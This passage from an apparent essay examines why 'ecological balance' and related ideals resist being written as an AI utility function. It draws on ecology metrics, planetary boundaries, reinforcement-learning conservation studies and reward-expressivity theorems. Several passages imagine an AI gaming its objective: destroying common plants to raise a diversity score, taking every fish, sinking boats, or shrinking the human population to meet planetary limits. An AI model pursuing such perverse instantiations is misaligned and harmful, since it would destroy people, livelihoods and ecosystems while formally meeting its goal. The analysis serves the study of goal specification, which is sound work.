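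In 1930 Charles Elton, a founder of animal ecology, denied that nature had any balance and doubted that it ever had. Animal populations constantly rise and fall, and every change in one species disturbs others that are already varying for other reasons. Some of Elton's contemporaries thought of a plant community as a superorganism, with species as its organs. Ecologists increasingly questioned this view from 1947, and within 25 years most had accepted that species are distributed largely independently of one another. Simberloff reports that academic ecologists now regard the balance of nature as a panchreston, a term with so many meanings that it explains nothing.

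Root (2019), in *The ‘balance of nature’ is an enduring concept. But it’s wrong*, describes a study that became a textbook case of balance. In the 1950s the ecologist Robert MacArthur found five species of warbler sharing a forest in Maine by using different parts of the same trees. When Bik Wheeler set out to repeat the study in 2014, people had left the forest largely alone, but Wheeler found only two of MacArthur's species, along with a few new ones.

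One might try to rescue the idea by identifying balance with equilibrium, a state that doesn't change unless something disturbs it. But real populations always vary, and Simberloff points out that it is arbitrary how much variation still counts as equilibrium. Kim Cuddington, a professor at the University of Waterloo in Canada, has a different objection, which is that the metaphor of balance has loaded the mathematical term with values. In a standard model, a population of size N grows at the rate

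r × N × (1 − N/K),

where r is its growth rate when it is small and K is the largest population the habitat can support. The rate is zero when N equals K, but also when N is zero, so extinction is an equilibrium too. Nothing in the equation makes one better than the other. In the same way, a lake may be in a stable state when it is clear and full of fish, and in another when algae have choked it. People who say that the second lake has lost its balance usually mean that they liked it better before.

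People who believe in a balance of nature also disagree about what to do. Some think the balance is so delicate that humans should interfere as little as possible, and others think it is so robust that nature will recover from any damage. Cuddington told Root that both are wrong. Ecologists who think that change is constant often want people to intervene more, for instance by setting controlled fires or bringing back wolves. Two programmers who wrote "ecological balance" in their notes might therefore want opposite things from an AI.

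A programmer can drop the metaphor and keep the concern behind it. Simberloff notes that the environmentalist Bill McKibben writes about balance *with* nature, not the balance *of* nature. McKibben might want ecosystems that withstand shocks, a wide variety of species, or limits on what humans do to the planet. Scientists have ways of measuring each of these.

### A stable forest and a stable pond

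Stability has at least four meanings. *Stability in plant–pollinator communities across organizational levels* distinguishes how little a community varies over time, whether it persists, how well it resists a disturbance, and how well it recovers from one. Researchers don't always say which they mean. According to *Geographic and thematic gaps in wildfire resilience research*, only 343 papers on resilience to wildfires, 21.9% of those examined, defined resilience.

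Mentges, Clark and colleagues (2024) give formulas for four aspects of stability in *Accounting for effects of growth rate when measuring ecological stability*. Resistance is the amount of living matter just after a disturbance, divided by the amount before. Recovery is the same ratio at some later date. Temporal stability is the average amount divided by its standard deviation. Resilience is the speed at which the system returns to its earlier state.

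They simulated two species that were identical except that one grew five times as fast. Both began with 50 units of living matter, the most their habitat could support, and lost 40. Their growth equation gives the following shares of the original amount:

| Time since the loss | Fast grower | Slow grower |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| 1 step | 29% | 22% |
| 10 steps | 97% | 40% |

The fast grower recovers better. It also appears more resistant if the first measurement comes a step late, although both species lost the same amount. Real growth rates differ far more than this, from about 0.003 per day for tropical forest trees to above 5 per day for some microbes. An AI that maximised recovery would therefore have a reason to replace rainforests with ponds of bacteria.

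Mentges and colleagues suggest a correction that measures time in units of each species' growth, so that species that differ only in how fast they grow get similar scores. They recommend using the corrected and uncorrected measures together. Using both is sensible for research, but an AI needs to know how much it matters that a forest takes centuries to grow back, which matters a great deal to the people and animals who live in it.

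Robert May showed that networks with random interactions become less stable as they become more diverse. Before 1970, most ecologists had thought that diverse ecosystems were the most stable. Suppose a network has S species that each limit their own numbers, any two species interact with probability C, and σ is the typical strength of an interaction compared with a species' effect on itself. A large network is almost certainly stable when σ × √(S × C) is below 1 and almost certainly unstable when it is above 1. With σ = 0.2 and C = 0.25, the limit is 100 species.

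Real food webs have patterns in how their groups of organisms are linked. *Mediating role of food web structure in linking diversity to multidimensional stability* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) analysed models of 217 marine food webs. Webs with more groups had a smaller share of the possible links between them, and these sparser webs resisted large disturbances better and recovered faster. But webs with more groups tended to return more slowly to equilibrium after small disturbances. When the analysis ignored the links, diversity was roughly unrelated to resistance or recovery. These are correlations across models, so they don't show what would happen if an AI added species to a real sea. Feng and colleagues warn that extra species may not make an ecosystem more stable until its food web has reorganised, which can take decades. A programmer who wants both diversity and stability can't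 assume that an AI will achieve one by pursuing the other.

### Choosing a date

Recovery means returning to an earlier state, so someone has to choose which one. *Reference state and benchmark concepts for better biodiversity conservation in contemporary ecosystems* describes how a 2019 global assessment used several baselines. The assessment found that ecosystems had declined by 47% compared with prehistory, habitats had lost 30% of their integrity compared with a world without human impact, and 680 vertebrate species had died out since 1500. The Living Planet Index, which tracks the abundance of vertebrates, uses 1970 as its baseline.

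An AI that had to restore an ecosystem would act differently depending on which past date it aimed for. In North America, conservation biologists usually aim for 1492, when Columbus arrived. In *Restoring Nature's Backbone*, Donlan calls this the default "just because it is" and thinks it makes more ecological sense to go back about 13,000 years, to the arrival of the first humans, who helped drive many large vertebrates to extinction. An AI might bring back herds of bison to match 1492, but try to recreate mammoths if it used the earlier date.

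Some ecosystems would keep changing even if people left them alone. *Resistance and Resilience of Species Composition* notes that common measures of stability assume a reference state around which a community fluctuates, but many communities change in one direction, as when the climate warms or one kind of vegetation gradually replaces another. If a meadow is turning into a forest, an AI would have to cut down young trees indefinitely to keep it in balance in this sense.

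*Importance of Baseline Specification in Evaluating Conservation Interventions* describes the alternative of comparing the result with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a marsh has 1,000 nesting birds, and the number would fall to 600 without protection. If an AI's protection keeps it at 800, the marsh has 200 fewer birds than at the baseline date but 200 more than it would have had without protection. The second comparison better measures whether the AI has helped. But it makes balance, like freedom and fair draws, depend on events that never took place. It also gives the AI a reason to make gloomy forecasts, because its work looks better if it predicts that only 100 birds would have survived without it.

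### Ten species or four

Diversity doesn't need a baseline date, and ecologists have a well-developed family of formulas for it. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the different species at a site, its Hill number of order q is

D = (p₁^q + p₂^q + …)^(1/(1−q)).

The result is an effective number of species. If all the species at a site are equally common, D equals the number of species there. At q = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so D is the value the formula approaches as q nears 1. Small values of q emphasise rare species and large values emphasise dominant ones (*An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity*, 2026).

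Suppose one site has ten species, of which one makes up 91% of the individuals and the other nine make up 1% each. Another site has four species that make up 25% each.

| Order (q) | Ten unequal species | Four equal species |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 4 |

At order 0, every species counts equally however rare it is. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) calls this the most common measure of diversity in both ecology and the popular media, but notes that it ignores the balance between the species present. At order 2, the Hill number is 1 divided by the chance that two individuals picked at random belong to the same species. For the first site, that chance is 0.91² + 9 × 0.01² = 0.829. The ranking of the two sites reverses at an order of about 0.43. A programmer has to choose the order q, like the aversion to inequality in Atkinson's rule, because the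 word "diversity" doesn't determine it.

The formula works well for describing ecosystems that already exist, but it would be a bad goal for an AI. At order 0, an AI could get the maximum score by keeping a few members of every species in a zoo. At any higher order, the score for a given set of species is highest when all of them are equally common. If the first site has 100 plants, an AI could raise its order-2 score from 1.2 to 10 by destroying 90 of the 91 common ones. In the sea, the score would favour equal numbers of blue whales and krill, which would leave the whales without enough food to survive.

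Hill numbers also treat all species as equally different, as *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) points out. Losing one of two nearly identical beetle species counts as much as losing the only elephant species, if they are equally common. This is the same problem as with the red and blue cars that counted as two options. One solution at order 2 is to divide 1 by the average similarity of two randomly chosen individuals. If a field has equal numbers of two plants with a similarity of 0.9, the average is 0.95 and the diversity is about 1.05. If their similarity is only 0.2, the average is 0.6 and the diversity is about 1.67. The ordinary Hill number is 2 in both cases.

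Pattanaik and Xu, who showed how plausible axioms lead to counting options, also worked on this problem later. *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity* (Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu, 2002) discusses a measure that needs only a judgment about which pairs are similar. It divides a set into the smallest possible number of groups whose members are all similar to each other, and counts the groups. Suppose that wolves are similar to coyotes and coyotes to foxes, but wolves are not similar to foxes. The three species form two groups, and wolves and foxes alone also form two, so the extinction of coyotes would not change the measured diversity.

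Bossert and colleagues stress that they are measuring diversity, not saying how desirable it is. This distinction is important for a programmer because diversity can come from things that hardly anyone who values biodiversity wants. The parasites that cause malaria add to the diversity of life, and an AI could add much more by engineering millions of new species of mosquito.

### Nine limits for the planet

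In 2009, scientists introduced the planetary boundaries, which are limits to human pressure on nine parts of the Earth system. They are the most influential attempt to define a safe state for the whole planet. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) in Germany now assesses them every year. The assessment uses 14 measurements, according to its interactive companion, Globaïa's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026).

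Humans have crossed seven of the nine boundaries, according to PIK's *Planetary Health Check* (2026). Sangomla (2026), in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, gives the details:

| Status in 2026 | Boundaries |
|---|---|
| High risk | Climate change, biosphere integrity, nutrient flows, synthetic substances and other novel entities |
| Increasing risk | Land use, freshwater, ocean acidification |
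| Safe | Aerosols in the atmosphere, the ozone layer |

The boundaries have some advantages over stability and diversity. There is a reason for their baseline, the Holocene, because people developed farming and cities during this period of about 11,700 years. Many of the measurements are also physical quantities, which a programmer can specify without knowing anything about consciousness or justice. For example, the concentration of carbon dioxide has reached 426 parts per million, compared with 280 before industrialisation and a boundary of 350.

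The choice of 350 rather than 340 or 380 is harder to explain. Thompson (2026), in *9 ‘boundaries’ keep Earth livable. We’ve breached 7 of them*, quotes the Earth scientist Katherine Richardson, who compares crossing a boundary to having high blood pressure, which raises the risk of a heart attack but doesn't guarantee one. If risk rises gradually, where to set the limit depends partly on how much risk people are willing to accept, which can't be determined by measuring the atmosphere.

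The limits can also conflict. One measure of biosphere integrity is the share of plant growth that humans take from ecosystems. *Identifying the safe operating space for food systems* puts the boundary at about 10% of the Holocene level, and *How Circular Can the Chemical Industry Sector Be(come)?* puts the present share at about 30%. Replacing coal and oil with plant material could help the climate, but it would increase this share and use more land. An AI that couldn't satisfy every limit at once would need to know which to exceed, and by how much.

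### Two ways to reward a safe planet

In *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies* (2019), Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues trained an AI to keep a simulated world within limits. Their simpler model has three variables: excess carbon in the atmosphere, economic output, and knowledge of renewable energy. Excess carbon has to stay below 345 billion tonnes, and output has to stay above $40 trillion a year, a minimum that represents protecting people from poverty. The AI can slow economic growth, promote renewable energy through taxes and subsidies, do both or do neither.

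Strnad and colleagues tried two reward functions. The survival reward gives the AI 1 point for every step within the limits and nothing otherwise. The distance reward grows with the world's distance from the limits. With the distance reward, the AI always ended up with an economy that ran on renewable energy. With the survival reward, it sometimes did the same, but in other runs it kept a fossil-fuel economy close to the limits. Strnad and colleagues call this region the "backwaters". A world there can never reach the region where management is unnecessary, so it stays within the limits only if somebody keeps managing it for ever.

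Neither reward captures balance very well. The survival reward gives the same score to a world well within the safe limits and one that a small error could push outside them. The distance reward corrects this, but it has no maximum, because the AI can always get further from the poverty limit by growing the economy. The safest state in this model is therefore one with unlimited economic output, which many environmentalists would not expect to rank highest for ecological balance.

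In a more detailed model, the AI at first often learned to do nothing between years 20 and 60. This kept the world within the limits for decades, but carbon exceeded its limit after year 100. The AI needed many more rounds of training to learn to act early. It could practise because the simulation restarted after every failure, but the real planet can't be restarted.

### Carbon against permafrost

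Ecological goals can conflict even on a single patch of land. *BoreaRL* (Dsouza, Ofosu and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator in which an AI manages a northern forest to store carbon and keep the permafrost frozen. Every year the AI can plant or remove trees and change the share of conifers. Dense conifers absorb a lot of carbon. They also keep some snow off the ground, which lets the winter cold into the soil, but their dark needles take in more heat from the summer sun.

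The permafrost reward depends on how much heat leaves and enters the deep soil during the year, in megajoules per square metre:

(cooling − 2.5 × warming)/40.

Warming counts two and a half times as much as cooling because thawing is often irreversible. If 60 units of heat leave the soil and 30 enter it, the reward is (60 − 2.5 × 30)/40 = −0.375, even though the soil has lost heat overall. The carbon reward is mainly half the number of kilograms of carbon that each square metre gains, so if the same forest gained 1 kilogram per square metre, its carbon reward would be about 0.5. The carbon reward also includes some bonuses and penalties, and both rewards have to stay between −1 and 1.

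Whether this was a good year for the forest depends on how much weight carbon gets. Dsouza and colleagues combine the rewards as a weighted average, so the total is positive if carbon has more than about 43% of the weight and negative if it has less. A programmer can learn from ecology how heat moves through soil, but not what the weight should be.

The carbon goal was also easier to learn than the permafrost goal. An AI with only the carbon goal improved quickly and grew about 1,280 trees per hectare. One with only the permafrost goal hardly improved, and kept between 1,000 and 1,020 trees per hectare, with more deciduous trees. The difference probably comes in part from the long delay between a decision about trees and its effect on the frozen ground. It doesn't come from a problem of definition, since both goals had exact formulas.

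### Which species count most

Conservation planners can protect only a limited area of land or sea, and have to choose where. CAPTAIN, which the biologist Daniele Silvestro and colleagues introduced in 2022, was the first system to treat this as a series of decisions that an AI could learn to make. Its reward was based on changes in species' extinction risk, with a penalty for cost.

Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expected Value*, tested a successor on data about 583 marine species in New Zealand. The AI could protect 17,000 squares on a map. This budget was a fixed constraint, not a penalty for cost as in the original. For each square that it chose, the AI received a reward according to how much more valuable the square was than the average of those still available. Quintero Ossa and colleagues then projected how many species would fall into each of the standard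 categories of risk. The table compares no protection with two of the five AI plans they tested. Plan A used CAPTAIN's original training method with smaller steps, and plan B used a new method that concentrated on the worst quarter of simulated outcomes:

| | No protection | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically endangered | 60 | 5 | 5 |
| Endangered | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Vulnerable | 30 | 6 | 8 |
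| Near threatened | 86 | 27 | 20 |
| Least concern | 395 | 545 | 548 |

All five plans left only 5 or 6 species critically endangered. These are projections from a simulation, and Quintero Ossa and colleagues trained each system only once, so small differences between plans may be due to chance. Even if the numbers were exact, it would be unclear which plan is better. Plan B leaves more species in the safest category, but if a plan gets one penalty point for each near threatened species, two for each vulnerable one, three for each endangered one and four for each critically endangered one, plan A is better, with 59 points against plan B's 62.

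The AI's actual reward gives the most weight to the habitat of endangered and critically endangered species. The different training methods therefore mostly agreed about protecting these areas, and disagreed about the much larger areas that matter to less threatened species. Giving priority to species in danger seems reasonable, much like giving priority to the worst-off people. But it is a choice about fairness between species, and a programmer could instead, for example, give more weight to species on which many others depend.

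Quintero Ossa and colleagues intend such systems to advise people, who would still have to deal with the law, politics and those who use the sea. This role is much more modest than the one Bostrom's programmer has in mind. The reward works because a person has already limited the system to choosing squares on a map, whereas an AI that could do anything might find it easier to save the fish by sinking every fishing boat.

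### Good for whom?

Happiness always belongs to somebody, but it isn't obvious whom a balanced ecosystem benefits. It could be people, animals, species or the ecosystem itself.

The planetary boundaries are mainly meant to protect people. *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* describes their purpose as minimising risks to the survival of humanity, and *Our future in the Anthropocene biosphere* appeals to humanity's self-interest. If this is the only reason to care about ecological balance, it isn't a separate ideal, and the programmer should give the AI a goal about human lives instead. The AI would then protect forests as long as people needed them, but might replace them if it invented a cheaper way to clean the air.

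A fishery shows how fragile this protection is. Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, trained an AI to maximise the total catch over time, with later catches counting for less. It learned to leave enough fish in the sea for the population to keep growing, and when they applied it to records of Argentine hake from 1986 to 2014, it recommended much lower quotas than the actual catches. But the AI spares fish only because this increases the total catch it is trained to maximise. Suppose a species can grow by at most 3% a year and the AI values next year's catch 5% less than this year's. A fish left in the sea then becomes at most 1.03 fish next year, which the AI values at about 0.98 of a fish today. If catching them costs nothing, the AI gets the highest total by taking every fish at once.

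If balance means what is good for individual animals, the goal changes again. Bringing wolves back to Yellowstone may have been good for the ecosystem, but it was bad for the elk they ate. Many wild animals die young from hunger, disease or predators. An AI that maximised the happiness of all animals might therefore get rid of wolves, whereas one that restored ecosystems would increase their numbers. So happiness and ecological balance can conflict even when humans aren't involved.

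Some people think that species or ecosystems matter in themselves. The philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last person on Earth destroying every living thing, painlessly if need be, and thought this would be wrong. Suppose that only plants are left to destroy. Nobody will ever miss them, and as far as we know, they don't feel anything. If burning the last forest would still be wrong, some things have value without being good for anybody who could experience them.

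A sceptic can reply that our intuitions come from ordinary cases, in which burning a forest does hurt people and animals, and that they are hard to set aside. Hedonists make the same reply about the experience machine, and it is difficult to refute. But a utility function can include the forest either way, since it assigns numbers to worlds and not to the feelings in them. This makes the task easier in one respect, because the program needn't work out what it is like to be a forest. It also removes a way to check the answer, since people can complain if an AI misjudges what makes them happy, but the programmer can't ask an ecosystem whether q should be 0 or 2.

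### A safe planet with nobody on it

The environmentalist Aldo Leopold thought that an action is right if it tends to preserve the integrity, stability and beauty of the community of living things. Leopold had doubts about the phrase "balance of nature", so one can reject the metaphor and keep the ideal. The philosopher Tom Regan called this kind of view environmental fascism because it seems to allow sacrificing individuals for the good of the whole. Conservationists already kill rats and goats on islands to protect rare birds and plants, and the same reasoning could seem to justify killing humans, who have done far more damage.

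Most defenders of Leopold's view reply that it adds to our duties towards other people rather than replacing them. This is a good reply for a person, who has many values at once, but it doesn't help if ecological balance is an AI's only final goal. Population is the first item in a list of growing human pressures on the planet that Sangomla quotes from PIK's report. If humans had to cut their share of plant growth from 30% to 10%, and each person went on using the same amount, the population would have to shrink by two thirds. People could also eat less meat or waste less food, but a maximiser would choose whatever was quickest and most certain. It might not need violence, since it could make sure that few children were born.

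The nine planetary boundaries define a "safe operating space for humanity", but a planet without any humans can be within all nine. Meeting the boundaries that way would be an unusually pure case of perverse instantiation, since scientists set them to keep people safe.

One solution is to add a minimum for people, as Strnad and colleagues did, but it matters what the minimum measures. In their simpler model, it applies to total economic output, so a powerful AI could meet it with automated factories that produced $40 trillion worth of goods for nobody. In their more detailed model, the minimum is $7,850 of consumption per person per year. One million people could meet that as well as eight billion, and it would be much easier to keep their carbon emissions low. The simulated AI could not build such factories or shrink the population, because it could choose only policies such as taxes, subsidies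 and nature protection. If an AI had more options, the programmer would have to decide how many people there should be, which is the same question that makes it so hard to choose between total and average happiness.

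## Which features make an ideal hard to write as a utility function

Some of these difficulties would arise for any goal that is even slightly abstract, as Petersen shows with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Instead of defining a paperclip, the programmer might have the machine scan one and tell it to make things like that. But the programmer would have to specify which similarities matter, since a copy could match the original in shape, history or the specks of dust on its surface. If the programmer added that a paperclip must be able to hold paper, clips would still qualify after the machine had turned all the paper, and everyone who might use it, into more clips. Petersen notes that the machine would be much less of a threat if a clip counted only when it had a real chance of being useful.

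That last condition is a modal feature, because it concerns what could happen to a clip. So even paperclips can raise one of the problems that make freedom hard to define. Both paperclips and noble ideals have to be translated from ordinary words into code, but the ideals require more decisions from the programmer. People also disagree more about those decisions, and have fought wars over what counts as just.

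### A function is not a table

Heylighen makes the stronger claim that nobody could specify a complete utility function for a realistic goal, because no physically possible computer could evaluate every outcome. If a chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible games, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms.

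The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a function need not be a table. The reward for winning at chess fits on one line and covers all those games. A rule that counted the commas in an answer would cover all 10²⁰⁰⁰ answers. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) lists eleven ways of representing a goal, including programs that compute rewards. Such a program can be short however many outcomes there are. No computer can go through all the outcomes to find the best one, but this limits how well an agent can maximise, not what its programmer can write down. Chess programs beat every human player despite this limit.

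Another version of the argument does concern writing the function down. If there were no pattern to which of the 10²⁰⁰⁰ answers are good and which are bad, no rule for sorting them could be much shorter than the full list, which would not fit in the universe. But people can recognise good answers they have never seen before, using brains of limited size, so their judgments must follow some pattern.

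Heylighen's better objection is that this pattern may not amount to a single utility function. Hungry people eat without restraint, and remember that they want to lose weight once they are less hungry. People are also unaware of many of the criteria they use. Even if a shopper could list 24 of them, nobody could say exactly how elegant a product is, or whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or only one and a half times. A utility function can account for hunger by including it in the description of the situation, but nobody knows what weights to give the criteria. The main obstacle is therefore finding the right function, which has little to do with the number of outcomes.

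### What a sum of rewards cannot express

Some goals can be defined exactly but cannot be expressed as Markovian rewards, which depend only on the present state and action. Skalse and Abate studied agents with several separate rewards, such as one for Ann's welfare and one for Bob's. Such an agent needs a rule that ranks policies (complete strategies for acting) by the expected total of each reward. Skalse and Abate proved that a single Markovian reward can rank all policies in the same way as the rule only if a weighted sum of the separate rewards does too. They note that this resembles Harsanyi's theorem about adding up people's utilities.

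A weighted sum of people's expected totals cannot rank a coin toss above both of the outcomes it decides between. Suppose one policy gives Ann 1 and Bob 0, another gives Ann 0 and Bob 1, and a third tosses a coin between them, so that each person can expect ½. If the rule is to maximise the smaller of the two expected totals, the coin toss scores ½ and the other policies score 0. A weighted sum with weight a for Ann and b for Bob gives the first two policies a and b, and the coin toss (a + b)/2, which is never more than the larger of a and b. It therefore cannot represent the preference of someone who would rather toss a coin for a kidney, as in Diamond's objection.

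Skalse and Abate showed that three other kinds of rule also fail, except in trivial cases:

- **Strict priority.** An AI might have to minimise the risk of violating rights, and consider everything else only to break ties. Even if the programmer gives rights a weight of a million, an ordinary benefit will outweigh a small enough difference in risk.
- **Counting thresholds.** An AI might rank policies by how many of the nine planetary boundaries they respect. A weighted sum would let an unusually clean atmosphere make up for a ruined ocean.
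- **A minimum that comes first.** An AI might have to raise expected incomes to a certain level and then maximise something else. A weighted sum would either go on rewarding income above that level or give it too little weight below it.

Total happiness doesn't have this problem because it is already a weighted sum, with equal weights for everyone. This gives some mathematical support to Gabriel's suspicion that reinforcement learning suits utilitarianism better than it suits other moral views.

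The theorem is about ranking *all* policies. A programmer who only needs one policy to come out best can avoid the problem if that policy prescribes one action for each state, by setting the reward to 0 for the prescribed action and −1 for any other. But this requires knowing in advance what the AI should do in every state. Skalse and Abate consider the whole ranking because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training might find.

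Random choices remain a problem even then. No Markovian reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only best policy. Such a reward also can't make an AI choose at random between two patients, unless tossing a coin is itself an action that the programmer can reward. However, researchers have designed training methods that handle strict priority or minimum levels without first combining the rewards into one number.

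### Being able to return to the start

Skalse and Abate also considered tasks that depend on what an agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". The agent never has to go back, but it has to avoid any state from which it couldn't.

Suppose a robot can go from a hall into a storeroom, and we want it to remain able to leave. In one building the storeroom door opens from both sides, and in another it locks behind the robot. An ordinary reward depends only on where the robot is and what it does, so entering the storeroom must earn the same number in both buildings, and that number will be wrong in one of them. Skalse and Abate proved that if a task really depends on what is possible, each environment has an ordinary reward that ranks policies correctly, but no single ordinary reward does so in every environment.

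A programmer who knew the building could list the rooms with no way back, but nobody could list every irreversible change that an AI acting in the whole world might cause, such as the extinction of a species or the loss of a skill. Skalse and Abate sketch an alternative, which they did not build or test. While learning its main task, the agent also learns how likely it is to be able to return to the start from each place, and it receives less reward where a return is unlikely. Heitzig and Potham's power metric applies a similar idea to people and their possible goals.

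### Three meanings of "inexpressible"

Someone who calls an ideal inexpressible may mean any of three things:

- No Markovian reward can express it.
- No utility function over whole histories can express it.
- No utility function can express it, even if the programmer may redescribe the outcomes.

An agent can often overcome the limits of Markovian rewards by keeping a record of the past. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), an agent earns 1 for reaching a marketplace if it has collected gold and 1.1 if it has collected platinum. If the state is only the agent's position, no Markovian reward can distinguish the two cases, because the agent ends up in the same place in both. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) has a similar example in which an office robot earns 1, 2 and 10 for finishing its tasks in the right order.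 A reward machine tracks what the agent has done, and adding this record to the state makes the reward Markovian again. Returning stolen property requires the same kind of memory, but the record may have to go back centuries.

A utility function over whole histories can express more goals, because it can give any number to each complete course of events. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compared 17 ways of stating a goal and found that even this one has limits. For example, it can't express the goal of making something happen with a probability of at least 50%, where any higher probability is no better. If histories in which it happens get a higher number, a probability of 90% will count as better than 50%, and if they don't, 50% will count as no better than 10%. A rule that permits any risk of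 violating a right up to 0.1% has the same form. Subramani and colleagues also describe goals that no real-valued function of any kind can represent, and leximin has this problem. They suspect that the most expressive ways of stating goals are all impractical to optimise in general.

The difference between these meanings matters for maximin. Maximin is an ordinary utility function over histories if it applies to what people end up with. But no such function can express it if it applies to what each person can expect beforehand, as in Skalse and Abate's theorem, because it then ranks the coin toss above both of its possible results.

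The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences about gambles a utility function can represent. The preferences have to meet four conditions, and different ideals can break different ones:

| Condition | What it requires | An ideal that can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two options are comparable | Freedom, if each of two menus is better for some of the preferences a person might have |
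| Transitivity | If A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C | Democracy, if majorities go round in a circle |
| Continuity | If A ranks above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Human rights, if they have absolute priority |
| Independence | Swapping a prize in a gamble for an equally good one makes no difference | Justice, if a fair draw is better than either of its results |

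Human rights break continuity if they have absolute priority. Suppose the possible outcomes are curing a headache, doing nothing and killing someone. A gamble with any chance of killing someone is worse than doing nothing, while a certain cure is better, so no gamble between the cure and the killing is exactly as good as doing nothing.

Abel and Ho restate a theorem by Michael Bowling and colleagues about the extra condition that preferences must meet before a Markovian reward can represent them. The condition is, roughly, that past events cannot change which of two futures is better. Ownership breaks this condition. A future in which Ann gets her old bicycle back from Bob is better if he stole it, but not if he bought it.

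Almost all these failures disappear if the programmer is allowed to include the theft, the fairness of the draw and the unopened doors in the description of each outcome. As in consequentialising, the programmer could assign a world a utility of 1 if the AI always acted justly in it and 0 if it didn't. The same method would work equally well for an arbitrary rule, such as always turning left, but the code would still need a test for whether an action is just.

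The remaining failures come from ideals whose requirements contradict each other. However the programmer describes the outcomes, no ranking of populations can satisfy all four conditions that Eckersley discussed, and no voting rule can satisfy all five of Arrow's. People can't satisfy these requirements either, so somebody has to give one of them up. For other ideals, a suitable utility function almost certainly exists, but knowing this is of little use. The ideals differ in how much a program has to find out about a world before it can compute that world's utility, and in whether people agree about what the program should look for.

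### Arguments that never end

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that people will never stop disagreeing about the proper use of some concepts, and that this disagreement need not come from confusion. He imagined a sport a little like skittles, with no points and no judges, in which the champions are whichever team plays best. One team concentrates on speed and another on aim. Each team's supporters insist that theirs are the true champions, and they have good reasons, since speed and aim are both part of bowling well and no general principle decides which matters more.

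Gallie gave five conditions for calling a concept essentially contested:

1. People use it to express approval of an achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts.
3. People can reasonably rank the parts differently in importance.
4. New circumstances can change what counts as the achievement, in ways that nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others use the concept differently, and defends its own use against theirs.

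Gallie added two conditions to answer the objection that the teams are really playing different games and should stop using the same word. A concept is contested rather than confused only if all sides look back to a shared model and it is plausible that their competition helps to develop what they value.

Gallie's own examples of essentially contested concepts included democracy and social justice. Democracy can mean mainly that citizens can choose and remove their governments, that everyone has an equal chance of reaching political office, or that people take an active part in politics at all levels. These meanings share a model in the long tradition of revolts against inequality, including the French Revolution. Seventy years after Gallie wrote, V-Dem has separate indices for elections, equality and participation. *Essentially contested concepts* (Collier, Hidalgo and Maciuceanu, 2006)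 also uses democracy for one of its two extended applications of Gallie's framework.

Gallie found only two descriptions of social justice: people should get what they merit, or they should cooperate so that everyone who takes part has a decent life. Two now looks like too few, because Nozick's theory from the 1970s fits neither. It lets people give their money to someone who doesn't deserve or need it. But the theory's appearance is good evidence for Gallie's view that nobody can predict how such a concept will develop.

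Democracy, unlike a paperclip, is a contested concept, so a programmer who defines it takes a side in a political dispute and can't wait for experts to settle it. The definition may also become outdated, for instance once a single AI advises every voter. Whether the two sides share one concept or only a word matters less to the programmer, because either way the programmer has to choose a definition.

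### The six ideals side by side

The following table compares the ideals by six features. One column shows what each ideal depends on, which can include the present state of the world, its history, the chances people had, and what would have been possible.

| | Depends on | Individual or relational | Quantity or limit | Agreed measure | Agreed meaning | Danger at the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
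| Happiness | State | Individual | Quantity | Partly | Partly | High |
| Justice | All four | Relational | Both | Several that conflict | No | Medium |
| Freedom | Possibility, history | Both | Quantity | No | No | Medium |
| Human rights | History, chance | Relational | Limit | Court rulings | Mostly | Low as a limit, extreme as a total |
| Democracy | History, possibility | Relational | Limit | Partly | No | Fairly low |
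| Ecological balance | State, possibility | Relational | Limit | For its parts | No | Very high |

An ideal is harder to write as a utility function when it depends on more than the state of the world at one time, such as how that state came about or what else could have happened. Happiness is the easiest ideal in this respect. If it is pleasure or life satisfaction, it is a fact about people's minds at a particular time, although some philosophers also care about the order of good and bad years. Ecological balance comes next. A program can read the level of carbon dioxide from an instrument, but a forest's stability depends on how it would respond to a fire that may never happen. Judging democracy requires information about how a government came to power and whether voters could remove it. Judging whether someone violated a right requires information about who did what and which risks they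 took. Freedom depends mostly on what people could have done but didn't. Justice is the hardest because it can depend on who has what, how they got it, whether a lottery was fair, and what the victims of an injustice would otherwise have had.

**An ideal can be individual or relational.** A castaway alone on an island can be happy, but justice and democracy require other people. Freedom falls in between, because the castaway has options and no master, but in a society a person's options depend on what others do. Ecological balance is a relation among species and their surroundings. Relational ideals require a program to examine more of the world at once, but this doesn't always make them harder to write as a utility function. Justice and democracy are features of a whole society, so the programmer doesn't have to add them up across citizens. Much of the difficulty with happiness comes from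 adding it up across people, especially when the number of people can change.

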